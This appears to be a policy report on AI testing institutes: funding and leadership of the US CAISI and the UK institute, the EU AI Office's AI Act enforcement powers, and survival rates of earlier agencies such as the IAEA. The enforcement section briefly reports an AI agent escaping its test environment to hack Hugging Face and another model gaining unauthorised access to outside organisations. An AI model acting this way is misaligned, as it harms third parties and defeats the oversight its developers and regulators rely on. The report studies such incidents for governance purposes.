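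Politicians from the president's own party have asked for more money for the centre. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. At a hearing in January 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, told him the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). OpenAI has also asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. But in November an Associated Press report carried by ABC News still put its allocation at $10 million a year.

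The same report calls the centre tiny and mentions departures, but gives no headcount. The centre's budget suggests an upper limit. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $10 million would pay for 28 people and $15 million for 42, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts. Staff on loan from other agencies could raise the number, but the centre's own budget could hardly cover the 100 technical staff that the UK institute has.

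CAISI could raise more by accepting private money. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work, including CAISI's. IFP favours this for fellowships and partnerships, but says that public money should still pay for the core work. That limit would be important because a developer that helped pay for tests of its own models would gain influence over the testers, in addition to the influence it has through controlling their access to the models.

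### Three directors in four months

CAISI's leadership has been much less stable than its budget. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026) names him as Collin Burns. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months.

A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. The department expected to announce a successor within weeks, but the centre still had no permanent head in November. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, was running both the centre and the agency.

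During those months, CAISI's public reports stopped and Anthropic's models were withdrawn. Somebody who has held the director's post for a few weeks, or who must also run a billion-dollar agency, has little chance to build the relationships needed to win arguments over such decisions, though a permanent director might have lost these two as well. The turnover may also discourage recruits, who cannot know whether the next director will want their work.

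The centre's legal footing is also insecure, because a president can cancel an executive order without asking Congress. Members of Congress have tried to make it more secure. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would authorise three years of funding for the centre, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that follows AI regulation.

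The draft also contains a disputed clause on pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by federal ones. Including the centre in a broader legislative deal gives it a better chance of a vote, but opposition to that clause, which has nothing to do with testing, could defeat the whole bill. Even if the bill passed, it would only authorise spending, and Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

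### Three smaller institutes

Singapore gave the work of a safety institute to an existing research centre, which had received a S$50 million (about US$37 million) grant in 2022. The centre has since helped to lead all three of the Network's joint testing exercises, which makes it the best example of a small institute gaining influence abroad. It is responsible for testing, safe design and tracing the origin of digital content, so it did not need a mainly military or intelligence role to get started.

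Canada set aside C$50 million over five years in its 2024 budget, which the Centre for Future Generations considered modest but stable. At C$10 million a year, this is less than the American centre gets, but Canadian managers could plan several years ahead. Canada's institute later contributed some of the most useful criticism in the joint exercises, such as its explanation of why agents seemed safer in Farsi.

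Australia has been the slowest to set up its institute. It was a founding member of the Network in 2024 and took part in the joint tests of 2025, but its institute didn't get its first general manager, Kate Conroy, until May 2026, according to Australia's ABC News (2026). The industry department, which houses the institute, said then that her team was still working to establish it. A government can therefore join the Network and do some testing before its institute is fully working.

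The EU AI Office is the clearest example of a body backed by a law. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations expected that law to keep the office's funding stable, but noted that the office still had no chief scientist or head of its AI safety unit more than 104 days after its launch.

### Small budgets beside large companies

CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million. That is about £60 million at the exchange rate Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used in October 2026, the same as the average under the four-year plan. The gap is wider relative to the size of each government. IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted as large a share of its budget to its centre as Britain does.

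Both institutes are small beside the companies they test. In the British Budget package, OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in credits for their AI models to a new government biosecurity laboratory, which is separate from the British institute. That is more than three times the institute's average annual budget before the October increase. The comparison is only a rough guide to the difference in resources, because credits cost a company less than their listed price and are not a testing budget.

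The offer also puts a large gift at stake in the British government's relations with two companies whose models its own institute tests. The laboratory and the institute are separate, and nobody has shown that the credits influenced any test. But ministers would now risk losing the credits if they imposed a law the companies opposed.

An institute needs enough staff to test each new model in the short time before release, but it can manage with a smaller budget than a developer's because it doesn't have to build the models. The gap in resources therefore does the most harm when several companies release models in the same month, as they did in September 2026. An institute with 30 staff would then have to choose which models to test properly.

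### What helps an institute survive?

Support from more than one party seems to protect an institute from closure. The British institute survived the change from a Conservative government to two Labour ones, and the American one, CAISI, which has backers from both parties in Congress, survived the change from Biden to Trump. But CAISI's backing has not yet brought it a larger appropriation or a permanent director, and it did not stop the White House from suppressing its reports.

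Scarce technical staff are a less reliable explanation for why institutes survive. Britain has a good reason to keep its institute, because closing it would lose experts whom the civil service could not easily hire again. But the American centre has survived with far fewer people, so a large expert staff is not essential. An institute that depends on a few experts can also decline if they leave, even if its budget and name stay the same.

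A security role has helped Britain's institute attract money, with ministers citing cyber and biological threats to justify the latest increase. In the US it also attracted a stronger rival, the NSA, which the White House chose to decide which models to scrutinise once it saw hacking by AI as a matter of national security. Singapore's experience suggests that an institute can last without making security its main purpose.

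Neither of the two main institutes needed legislation to survive. The British institute did well without a statute, even when its parent department disappeared, because successive prime ministers wanted it and funded it for several years at a time. A statute would be more useful to an institute whose government had lost interest. It could fix the director's term, require regular reports and give the legislature the decision on closure, though it couldn't make ministers take the institute's advice.

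Three years is also too short to prove that these institutes are secure. If each of the two had faced a one-in-five chance of closure every year, independently of the other, both would still have lasted three years about 26% of the time. The wider Network gives slightly better evidence. All ten founding members still belonged to it in July 2026, 20 months after its first meeting, which would have happened only about 2% of the time at the same rate of closure. The real risk is probably lower than one in five a year, although Australia's slow start shows that membership is an imperfect sign of a working institute.

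On durability, the British record counts against the need for an international body, since Britain has kept a capable institute going through two changes of prime minister and a reorganisation of government. The American record gives some reason for one, but a treaty would fix only part of the problem. It could give the director of a joint body a fixed term and protect the post from any single government. Funding would be harder to secure, because Congress would probably still have to approve any US contribution, and a joint body that relied on that money could end up as short of funds as CAISI. States could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance or by capping any one member's share of the budget.

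## What does the EU AI Office show about oversight above the state?

The EU AI Office is the closest existing example of states delegating AI oversight. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and it applies one law, the AI Act, to general-purpose models in all 27 member states. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, fine its developer and order the model's withdrawal. By early December it had sent formal questions, but there was no public sign of a compulsory evaluation, a fine or a withdrawal.

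The member states gave up some control to make this possible. The AI Act is supranational, so it binds governments and companies directly, without needing each state's consent in each case. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, the Commission has sole authority over general-purpose models. France therefore can't exempt the French developer Mistral from the Act's rules for these models, or punish it separately for breaking them.

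Central enforcement avoids a problem the EU has had with data protection. There, 27 national authorities apply the same law, and critics complain that some lack resources and that the results are inconsistent, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A joint body with its own staff also doesn't have to wait for its slowest member, whereas the parts of the AI Act that depend on national governments have started slowly. By March 2026, only eight member states had given the Commission their single point of contact, which was due the previous August, as Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

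### What the Commission can demand

The Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, which may carry "systemic" risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. According to the European Commission, these developers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that they must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. The UK institute has no right to advance notice.

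Four articles of the Act contain the main powers. *Article 91*, as published on the European Commission's website, lets the Commission ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else needed to judge whether it is following the rules. Each request must state its purpose, its legal basis, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. An independent scientific panel can also ask the Commission to seek information the panel needs for its work.

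*Article 92* lets the Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board on which every member state has a seat. It can do so to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly when the scientific panel has raised an alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work and can require access to the model, including its source code.

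The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out the details of that access. Testers may get the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and the ability to inspect and alter its internal state while they use it. They may get everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the testers did, which would stop a company from studying the tests and training its next model to pass them. NIST's public description of CAISI's voluntary agreements includes nothing as extensive.

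The same regulation requires the Commission to consider any contracts the outside experts have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and it lets the developer under investigation object to an expert who seems to lack independence. These conditions are sensible but could be hard to apply. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and some of the best will have worked with a developer recently.

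If the Commission finds a problem, it can use Article 93 to ask the developer to comply with the Act, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them legally binding.

The Commission can enforce these requests with fines under *Article 101* of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies whether a company breaks the Act's substantive rules or refuses to give the Commission information, access to its model or a measure it has requested. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

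Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can then see the Commission's evidence, subject to limits that protect other firms' secrets. It can also challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A model could easily be replaced before a case about it ends. Anthropic, for example, replaced Mythos 5.1 after 69 days.

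The July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence, on first examination, points to a breach of the Act. The Commission therefore couldn't use this power against a dangerous model whose developer seemed to have followed every rule. Any order would also achieve little against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

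### The omnibus and the pressure to weaken the Act

Developers' duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the fines and other enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* keeps both dates.

The amendments came from the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which the EU adopted in July 2026. It mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category based on a system's purpose. Those rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The official explanation was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* adds that the Commission agreed to scale back parts of the Act to help European competitiveness, and that the US increasingly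 treats European technology rules as a trade issue. Whatever effect that pressure had, developers of frontier models still came under enforcement on schedule.

The omnibus also enlarged the Office's job. A model such as GPT-6 is legally distinct from the system built around it, such as a chatbot. The Office now has exclusive responsibility for many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for AI within very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties until the company complies.

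Those inspections show how much the Office depends on member states, because it has no police. If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help and may call the police, and in some countries the Office will first need a judge's permission. The judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but can't demand the case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule whether the Office's decision was lawful.

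The EU's arrangements have been more durable than the British and American ones. Peter Kyle removed bias from the UK institute's remit in a single speech. The omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments before it could take effect eight months later. Lawmakers could still weaken the rules for frontier models through the same process, but they would have to do it in public.

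### Who signed the Code of Practice?

The Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out in more detail one way to meet them. More than 25 companies have signed the code, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta is the most prominent developer to have refused.

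In the omnibus, the Parliament and the member states stressed that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the law. But signatories have less paperwork, the Commission has promised to trust them more, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests and more detailed questions.

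Meta had also stayed out of the American testing scheme until at least June 2026, and could lawfully operate without joining it. In the EU, Meta still has to follow the Act and must show its compliance in some other way. This is the clearest practical difference between a voluntary system and the European one.

The Commission has asked developers directly about outside evaluation instead of relying only on the Code. Under Article 92, it could also appoint experts to carry out evaluations.

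### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Two trade websites put the number of recipients at more than 30, in TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) and Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026).

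The Commission called each letter a "simple request for information". In the omnibus rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. Article 91, which covers models, contains no such exception, so developers probably had to reply. Still, the Commission seems to have started with its mildest power, requesting information, and to have used it in a mild form.

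The AI Office soon had harder questions to ask about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act, so his complaint may have been about timing.

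In October Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had sent both companies requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. The UK institute can also ask a company for more information, but it can't fine a company that fails to comply.

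Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One likely difficulty is that the agents misbehaved during tests, whereas much of the Act concerns models on the European market. Article 92 does not say that a model must be on sale before the Office can examine it, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reads the Act as allowing evaluations before release. The courts may have to settle the question. States drafting a treaty could avoid the same dispute by stating that it covers models still under development and models that a company uses only internally.

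The Commission has also threatened developers. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters on 11 September that it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions, which it has described as its "first tool of choice".

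Four months without a fine is little evidence of whether the AI Office is a determined regulator or a timid one. The Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act against large online platforms in 2023 and opened proceedings against X within months, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year. How the Office responds to the answers it has received will be a better test, especially if one of them is plainly inadequate.

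### Thirty-six people

The Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web. If reports of more than 30 recipients are right, the team has about one person for each developer. The UK institute, which does no enforcement, had more than 100 technical staff by March. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

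The omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office, but only within the EU's normal budget procedure, so the clause creates no posts by itself. The omnibus also gives the Office many more products to supervise. A small staff can send 30 letters, but reading the replies closely and testing several frontier models at once would take far more work.

The Office has made some progress on expertise. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models. The Commission is preparing a secure platform for testing advanced models with the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and its Joint Research Centre. The platform is due by the end of 2026, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The UK institute's accident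 in July is a reason to finish such a platform before attempting the riskiest tests.

### Waiting for Mythos

ENISA, rather than the AI Office, was the first EU body to get Anthropic's most restricted model. It waited months for it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos; the UK institute tests it |
| 1 June | Bloomberg reports that Anthropic will give ENISA access |
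| 12 June | The US orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals |
| 30 June | The US lifts the order |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

European politicians pressed for access to Mythos in the spring. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen in May, and Anthropic declined a committee's invitation to a hearing because of the short notice. Regnier warned that once the enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to the model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

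Anthropic then agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations, but the two sides still had to settle the terms (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). A source told Agence Europe that the EU needed a framework to guarantee secure access, so the EU may have caused some of the delay (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

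The American export order interrupted these talks. It came three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). The order cut off ENISA, but some early users, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version of the model, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out that such models help defenders only if defenders have reliable access to them. Even after the US government lifted the order, Mythos 5 was at first available only to approved American organisations.

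When ENISA finally got the model, Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Nothing suggests that the Commission had used Article 92. Access came 39 days after the Commission's powers began, so Anthropic may have preferred to agree before it was compelled to. But the company had already accepted the idea in June, and American restrictions had eased since then, so the timing alone does not show how much the Commission's powers mattered.

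ENISA may use Anthropic's model only for defence, and neither side has disclosed which configuration ENISA received. In September, the agency did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. Euronews calculated in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) that ENISA was three months behind Anthropic's selected partners. OpenAI, by contrast, gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

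The British case counts against the expectation that legal powers bring early access. The UK institute had no such powers, yet it tested Mythos in April. It had an established relationship with Anthropic and a large team that the company had reason to find useful. The EU had the world's most extensive AI law but few testers. In September, when the White House wanted to go first, neither the UK's relationship and team nor the EU's law was enough to get Mythos 5.1.

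Like British law, EU law can't solve that last problem. If the American export order had still been in force in August, a large European fine might have punished Anthropic without making the model available.

### How strong is the pull of the European market?

The Commission's power over American and Chinese developers comes mainly from their wish to sell in Europe. The Act applies to foreign companies that supply the EU market, and a fine based on worldwide turnover can be much larger than one based on European sales alone.

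A large market can threaten a heavy fine without giving developers a financial reason to leave. Suppose a developer earns 20% of its revenue in the EU and keeps a quarter of that as profit. Its EU profit equals 5% of its worldwide revenue, so it would do better to stay even if it paid the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide revenue every year. In a country that supplied only 2% of its revenue, its profit would equal 0.5% of worldwide revenue, and the same fine would make leaving the better choice. At this profit margin, a market has to supply at least 12% of the developer's revenue for the profit there to cover the fine. A developer that was still losing money would think more about future sales, but a large market would still have an advantage.

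Six countries that each supplied 2% of a developer's revenue would together reach the 12% that none could reach alone. This is the best argument the Office offers for joint oversight. It partly supports British ministers' fear of acting alone, but it also suggests that they should look for partners.

The effect on European users has been modest so far. According to GovAI's figures, companies have delayed or withheld only slightly more releases in the EU than in Britain. Most companies apparently think the European market is worth the trouble.

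But a developer can sell its ordinary models in Europe and keep its most dangerous one at home, as a research tool or for a few approved customers. The EU would then have little to threaten the developer with, and the Act might not apply to that model at all. Market access gives regulators much more influence over products that companies want to sell widely than over the restricted and internal models that may worry governments most.

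### What could a wider body copy?

The Office is good evidence that states will let a joint body regulate powerful companies, including ones they are proud of. France accepted a common enforcer for Mistral, and most leading American developers signed the Code. A wider body could also borrow much of the legal drafting. The rules on full access, switching off logs and experts' conflicts of interest would help even in a treaty with no fines.

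It would be far harder to copy what makes those rules work. The Commission can rely on a court whose judgments national authorities obey, a budget that does not depend on asking members for money after each dispute, and police and judges in every member state. The EU had all of these long before it regulated AI. A new treaty body would probably need each member to enforce its decisions under national law, and a company could look for the member that enforced them least.

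The Office is also less independent than a purpose-built technical agency could be. The Commission, which would have to fine OpenAI or Google, also negotiates trade with the US and wants European industry to adopt AI quickly. American officials who dislike a decision about a model can therefore threaten tariffs on unrelated goods. A body with no responsibility for trade would be a less convenient target for such threats, though its members would still feel the pressure.

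The most important difference may be membership, since the EU regulates frontier AI mostly from outside the countries that build it. A body that included the US might be less exposed to orders like the one that cut off ENISA, but it would have to give the US a say in its rules, which the EU did not have to do.

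## How did earlier technical agencies fare in their first years?

Most agencies survive their first three years, but their record by then is a poor guide to their later performance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 and carried out no nuclear inspections in its first three years. By its tenth year it had a working inspection system, but in 1991 its inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly on a site they had been visiting twice a year.

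The UK and US AI institutes are now three years old. Before judging them, it helps to know how similar agencies were doing at that age. If nine in ten agencies last three years, surviving that long doesn't prove much. A slow start is also no reason to dismiss an institute if good inspectorates have often done little by then.

### Choosing the comparisons

An analyst should choose the comparison group before looking at how its members fared. Otherwise, the analyst can easily pick successes to support a new agency, or failures to oppose it. For the AI institutes, a sensible group is every body that one or more governments set up to do a continuing job, tracked from its founding and including those that have since closed. Bodies that measure, test or inspect a technology are the closest match. The analyst should also define the possible outcomes in advance, because an agency can stay open and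 still do very little.

Large studies of agency survival come fairly close to following this rule, but histories of single agencies do not, because most are about agencies that became famous. Such histories can show how an agency got into trouble or recovered, but not how often agencies do so.

### How many bodies survive?

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the US government's official manual to list agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He left out advisory, research and multilateral bodies, and the manual omits the smallest offices. Of the 426 agencies he listed, 251 (59%) had closed by the end of 1997. Lewis gives the share as 62%, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the correct 59%.

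The agencies in the study existed for a combined 6,550 years, and about 3.8% of them closed in an average year. If that rate stayed constant, 89% would survive three years and 68% would survive ten. The real risk of closure changes with an agency's age, so these survival figures are only a rough guide.

International bodies seem less likely to die early. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had died, but only 47 (8% of all 561) had died within ten years of their founding. The true share may be slightly higher, because the paper counts an inactive organisation as dead only after ten years without activity, and the youngest organisations had existed for only about ten years.

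The organisations that ceased to exist lasted 23 years on average, and the risk of closure was highest in the first three decades. A three-year-old international body would therefore still have most of the years of highest risk ahead of it.

These rates depend on what counts as death. Lewis ignores a new name or a transfer to another department, but he counts an agency as closed if its name, location and functions have all changed. The UK institute plainly still exists, but it would count as closed on a very literal reading of this rule, because it has changed its name, dropped its work on bias and moved to the Cabinet Office. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts mergers and replacements as deaths, and these make up 101 of her 218 cases. When the United Nations replaced the League of Nations, for example, the League died but some of its work continued.

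### What changes the risk?

Both studies use a Cox model, which multiplies a baseline risk of closure at each age by a factor for each feature of the agency. Lewis estimates that the risk is about 1.7 times as high when the president is from a different party than the president at the agency's founding (the coefficient is 0.52, and *e*^0.52 ≈ 1.7). The risk roughly doubles when one party controls both the presidency and Congress. It roughly halves if a law created the agency.

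CAISI has faced several of these dangers at once. No law created it, the presidency has changed parties since its founding, and Republicans controlled both the White House and Congress in 2025 and 2026. The change of president and the unified government together multiply the risk by a little over three, which would raise the average of 3.8% a year to about 12%. At that rate, roughly three-quarters of agencies would survive two years, so CAISI's survival is mildly encouraging but not surprising.

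Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that technical and scientific international organisations had about a 40% lower risk of dying than economic ones with otherwise similar features. Security organisations had about an 80% higher risk than economic ones when she did not count mergers and replacements as deaths. An AI testing body would be hard to classify because its methods are technical but much of its work concerns weapons and hacking.

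Technical organisations survived the First World War at a higher rate than security organisations, though the numbers are small. Of the 19 technical organisations that existed when the war began, 17 survived, including the bodies that coordinate telecommunications and international post. Neither of the two security organisations did. One of the two technical organisations that closed was a secretariat founded in 1902 to standardise the names of drugs. It had only nine members and was still poorly established when the war cut its funding and made travel difficult. The World Health Organization took over its work after 1948.

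Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also found that organisations with more members were less likely to die. This doesn't prove that a large membership protects an organisation, because successful organisations also attract members. In a later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, she found that shocks from outside were a leading cause of death.

An international organisation can also survive losing a member. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that one country's departure may not affect how long an organisation lasts, whereas several departures raise the risk that it will end. The departure of a region's dominant power can even lead to reform. A joint AI body might therefore survive an American exit, but it would probably lose access to most of the leading models and could be left with little to test.

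### Organisations that exist but do little

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted 70 international economic organisations from the years 1948 to 2013 into three groups. About 52% were alive and functioning, 10% were dead, and 38% were what she calls "zombies", which still operate but make little progress towards their goals.

Gray compared the trade between an organisation's members with the amount that a standard economic model predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a shared language. She classed an organisation as a zombie if it was still active but its members traded less than predicted.

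This test is crude because trade depends on much that a secretariat can't control, and because an organisation may take on a different role. The West African group ECOWAS achieved little in trade but built what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa.

Gray's explanation for the difference is more useful for a testing body. She argues that organisations stay active when they can attract good staff and give them freedom to act. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively prosperous. As crime rose and the economy fell behind, the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts, and young professionals tended to leave once the job had improved their CVs. A joint AI body would face this problem from the start, because it would compete for staff with some of the best-paying companies in the world.

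However, inactivity can be temporary. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past before deciding how to respond. An organisation that merely keeps meeting can preserve its legal authority and expertise until political conditions improve. The IAEA did something close to this in its early years.

### The IAEA's slow start

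Fischer, in *Looking back*, describes a "shaky start". He worked at the agency from the beginning, so he knew the events at first hand, though he also had reasons to be loyal to it. President Eisenhower had proposed the agency in 1953 with four main tasks in mind:

- to reduce the American and Soviet stocks of material for nuclear weapons
- to distribute that material for peaceful uses, especially electricity
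- to check that nobody turned it back into weapons
- to serve as a clearing house for nuclear knowledge

None of these was expected soon when the agency opened. The superpowers would not give up their stocks, nuclear fuel was plentiful, and a UN conference in 1955 had already released most of the secret knowledge. The agency's board spent week-long sessions arguing about questions such as who should represent China. Staff kept busy with work that the founding statute did not mention, including technical assistance to developing countries.

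Inspections began slowly too. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, India proposed in 1958, with Soviet support, that the agency not set up an inspection division for the time being. The board rejected the idea by 17 votes to 6. In 1960 the agency had 465 staff but still no general inspection system. It approved its first system, which covered only smaller reactors, in January 1961 and carried out its first inspection, in Norway, in 1962. Inspectors normally had to give at least a week's notice, and the country being inspected could reject individual inspectors.

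The agency recovered because the Soviet Union changed its mind about inspections. In June 1963 its delegate told a startled board that his country had always considered them the agency's most important task. Fischer thinks the main reason was Soviet concern about West Germany's nuclear programme, helped by better relations with the US after the Cuban missile crisis. By the middle of 1964 the agency had inspection agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. In its tenth year it inspected a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, a much harder task.

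The Non-Proliferation Treaty then required its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material. To win their agreement, the agency normally limited inspectors to certain points at sites each state had declared. It could ask to look elsewhere, but never used that power at an undeclared site before the Gulf War.

Iraq exploited this limit. The agency inspected reactors at Iraq's main nuclear centre, but a high bank of earth hid much of the rest of the site. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and they found three secret programmes to enrich uranium. The head of the UN's weapons commission estimated that Iraq could have had enough material for a bomb within 12 to 18 months. A group of weapon designers later judged that Iraq had still been at least three years away from a crude weapon.

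The International Atomic Energy Agency correctly verified most of what Iraq showed it but did not know where else to look. It began a reform programme in 1993, and in 1997 its board approved a stronger protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

### Two later treaty bodies

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) started work much faster. Its treaty came into force in 1997 with detailed inspection rules already in it, and inspectors were at work within months. Its political crisis came in 2002, when the member states, after a campaign by the US, removed its director-general, José Bustani, before the end of his term. An international tribunal later ruled the removal unlawful, but he did not return. Even if a treaty prevents any one government from dismissing a director alone, a powerful government can still persuade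 enough others to help. The OPCW went on inspecting under new leadership.

The body that monitors nuclear tests has a different problem, which is that its treaty is not in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, but several states whose ratification it needs, including the US and China, have not ratified it. A preparatory commission in Vienna built a worldwide network of sensors anyway. In 2006, about ten years after the commission's founding, the unfinished network detected North Korea's first nuclear test. But the commission can't send inspectors to the site of a suspected test until the treaty comes into force.

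### Two American agencies

In March 1953 the commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, ousted Allen Astin, the director of the National Bureau of Standards (later NIST), over the bureau's tests of a battery additive, as Martin recounts in *Physics Today*. The bureau had condemned the product, AD-X2, which was meant to make car batteries last longer. Weeks claimed that the bureau had been "insufficiently objective", according to *American Quarterly*. The bureau was already half a century old, so the case shows what can happen to an established testing agency but is no guide to the early years.

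Scientists protested, and some threatened to resign. On 1 May Astin defended the bureau's work before about 500 physicists, according to the American Physical Society (APS 2024). Weeks first agreed to keep him for a few months and then, TIME reported, to retain him. Others were also testing the additive, so the evidence did not come from the bureau alone. NIST says that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did some of the most prominent tests for Congress.

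Astin's recovery depended on scientists who knew the bureau and were willing to defend it. A young institute has had less time to earn that support, and if most of its results are secret, outsiders may not know enough about its work to defend it.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment advised members on science and technology from 1972 until 1995, when it closed in the first year of a new Republican majority. The office had been created by law, which lowers the risk of closure in Lewis's model, but a legislature can stop funding an office that an earlier one founded.

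### What did the early years predict?

| Body | About year three | About year ten | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA (1957) | No general inspection system | Inspecting reactors and a plutonium plant | Missed Iraq's secret programme; stronger protocol in 1997 |
| Office of Technology Assessment (1972) | Open | Open | Closed after 23 years |
| Test-ban commission (1996) | US Senate rejected the treaty | Detected a North Korean test | Treaty still not in force |
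| OPCW (1997) | Inspecting | Inspecting, after the removal of its director-general | Still inspecting |

An agency's survival through its first three years was weak evidence that it would last. If a sound agency has a 1% chance of closing each year and a fragile one has a 10% chance, 97% of sound agencies and 73% of fragile ones would still be open after three years. A sound agency would therefore be only about 1.3 times as likely to survive that long. Ten years of survival would be better evidence, with a ratio of 2.6, but it would still not have revealed the danger to the Office of Technology Assessment.

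The amount of work an agency had done by its third year was not a much better guide to how it would turn out. The IAEA in 1960 would have looked like what Gray calls a zombie. The OPCW had done far more by the same age, yet both became working inspectorates.

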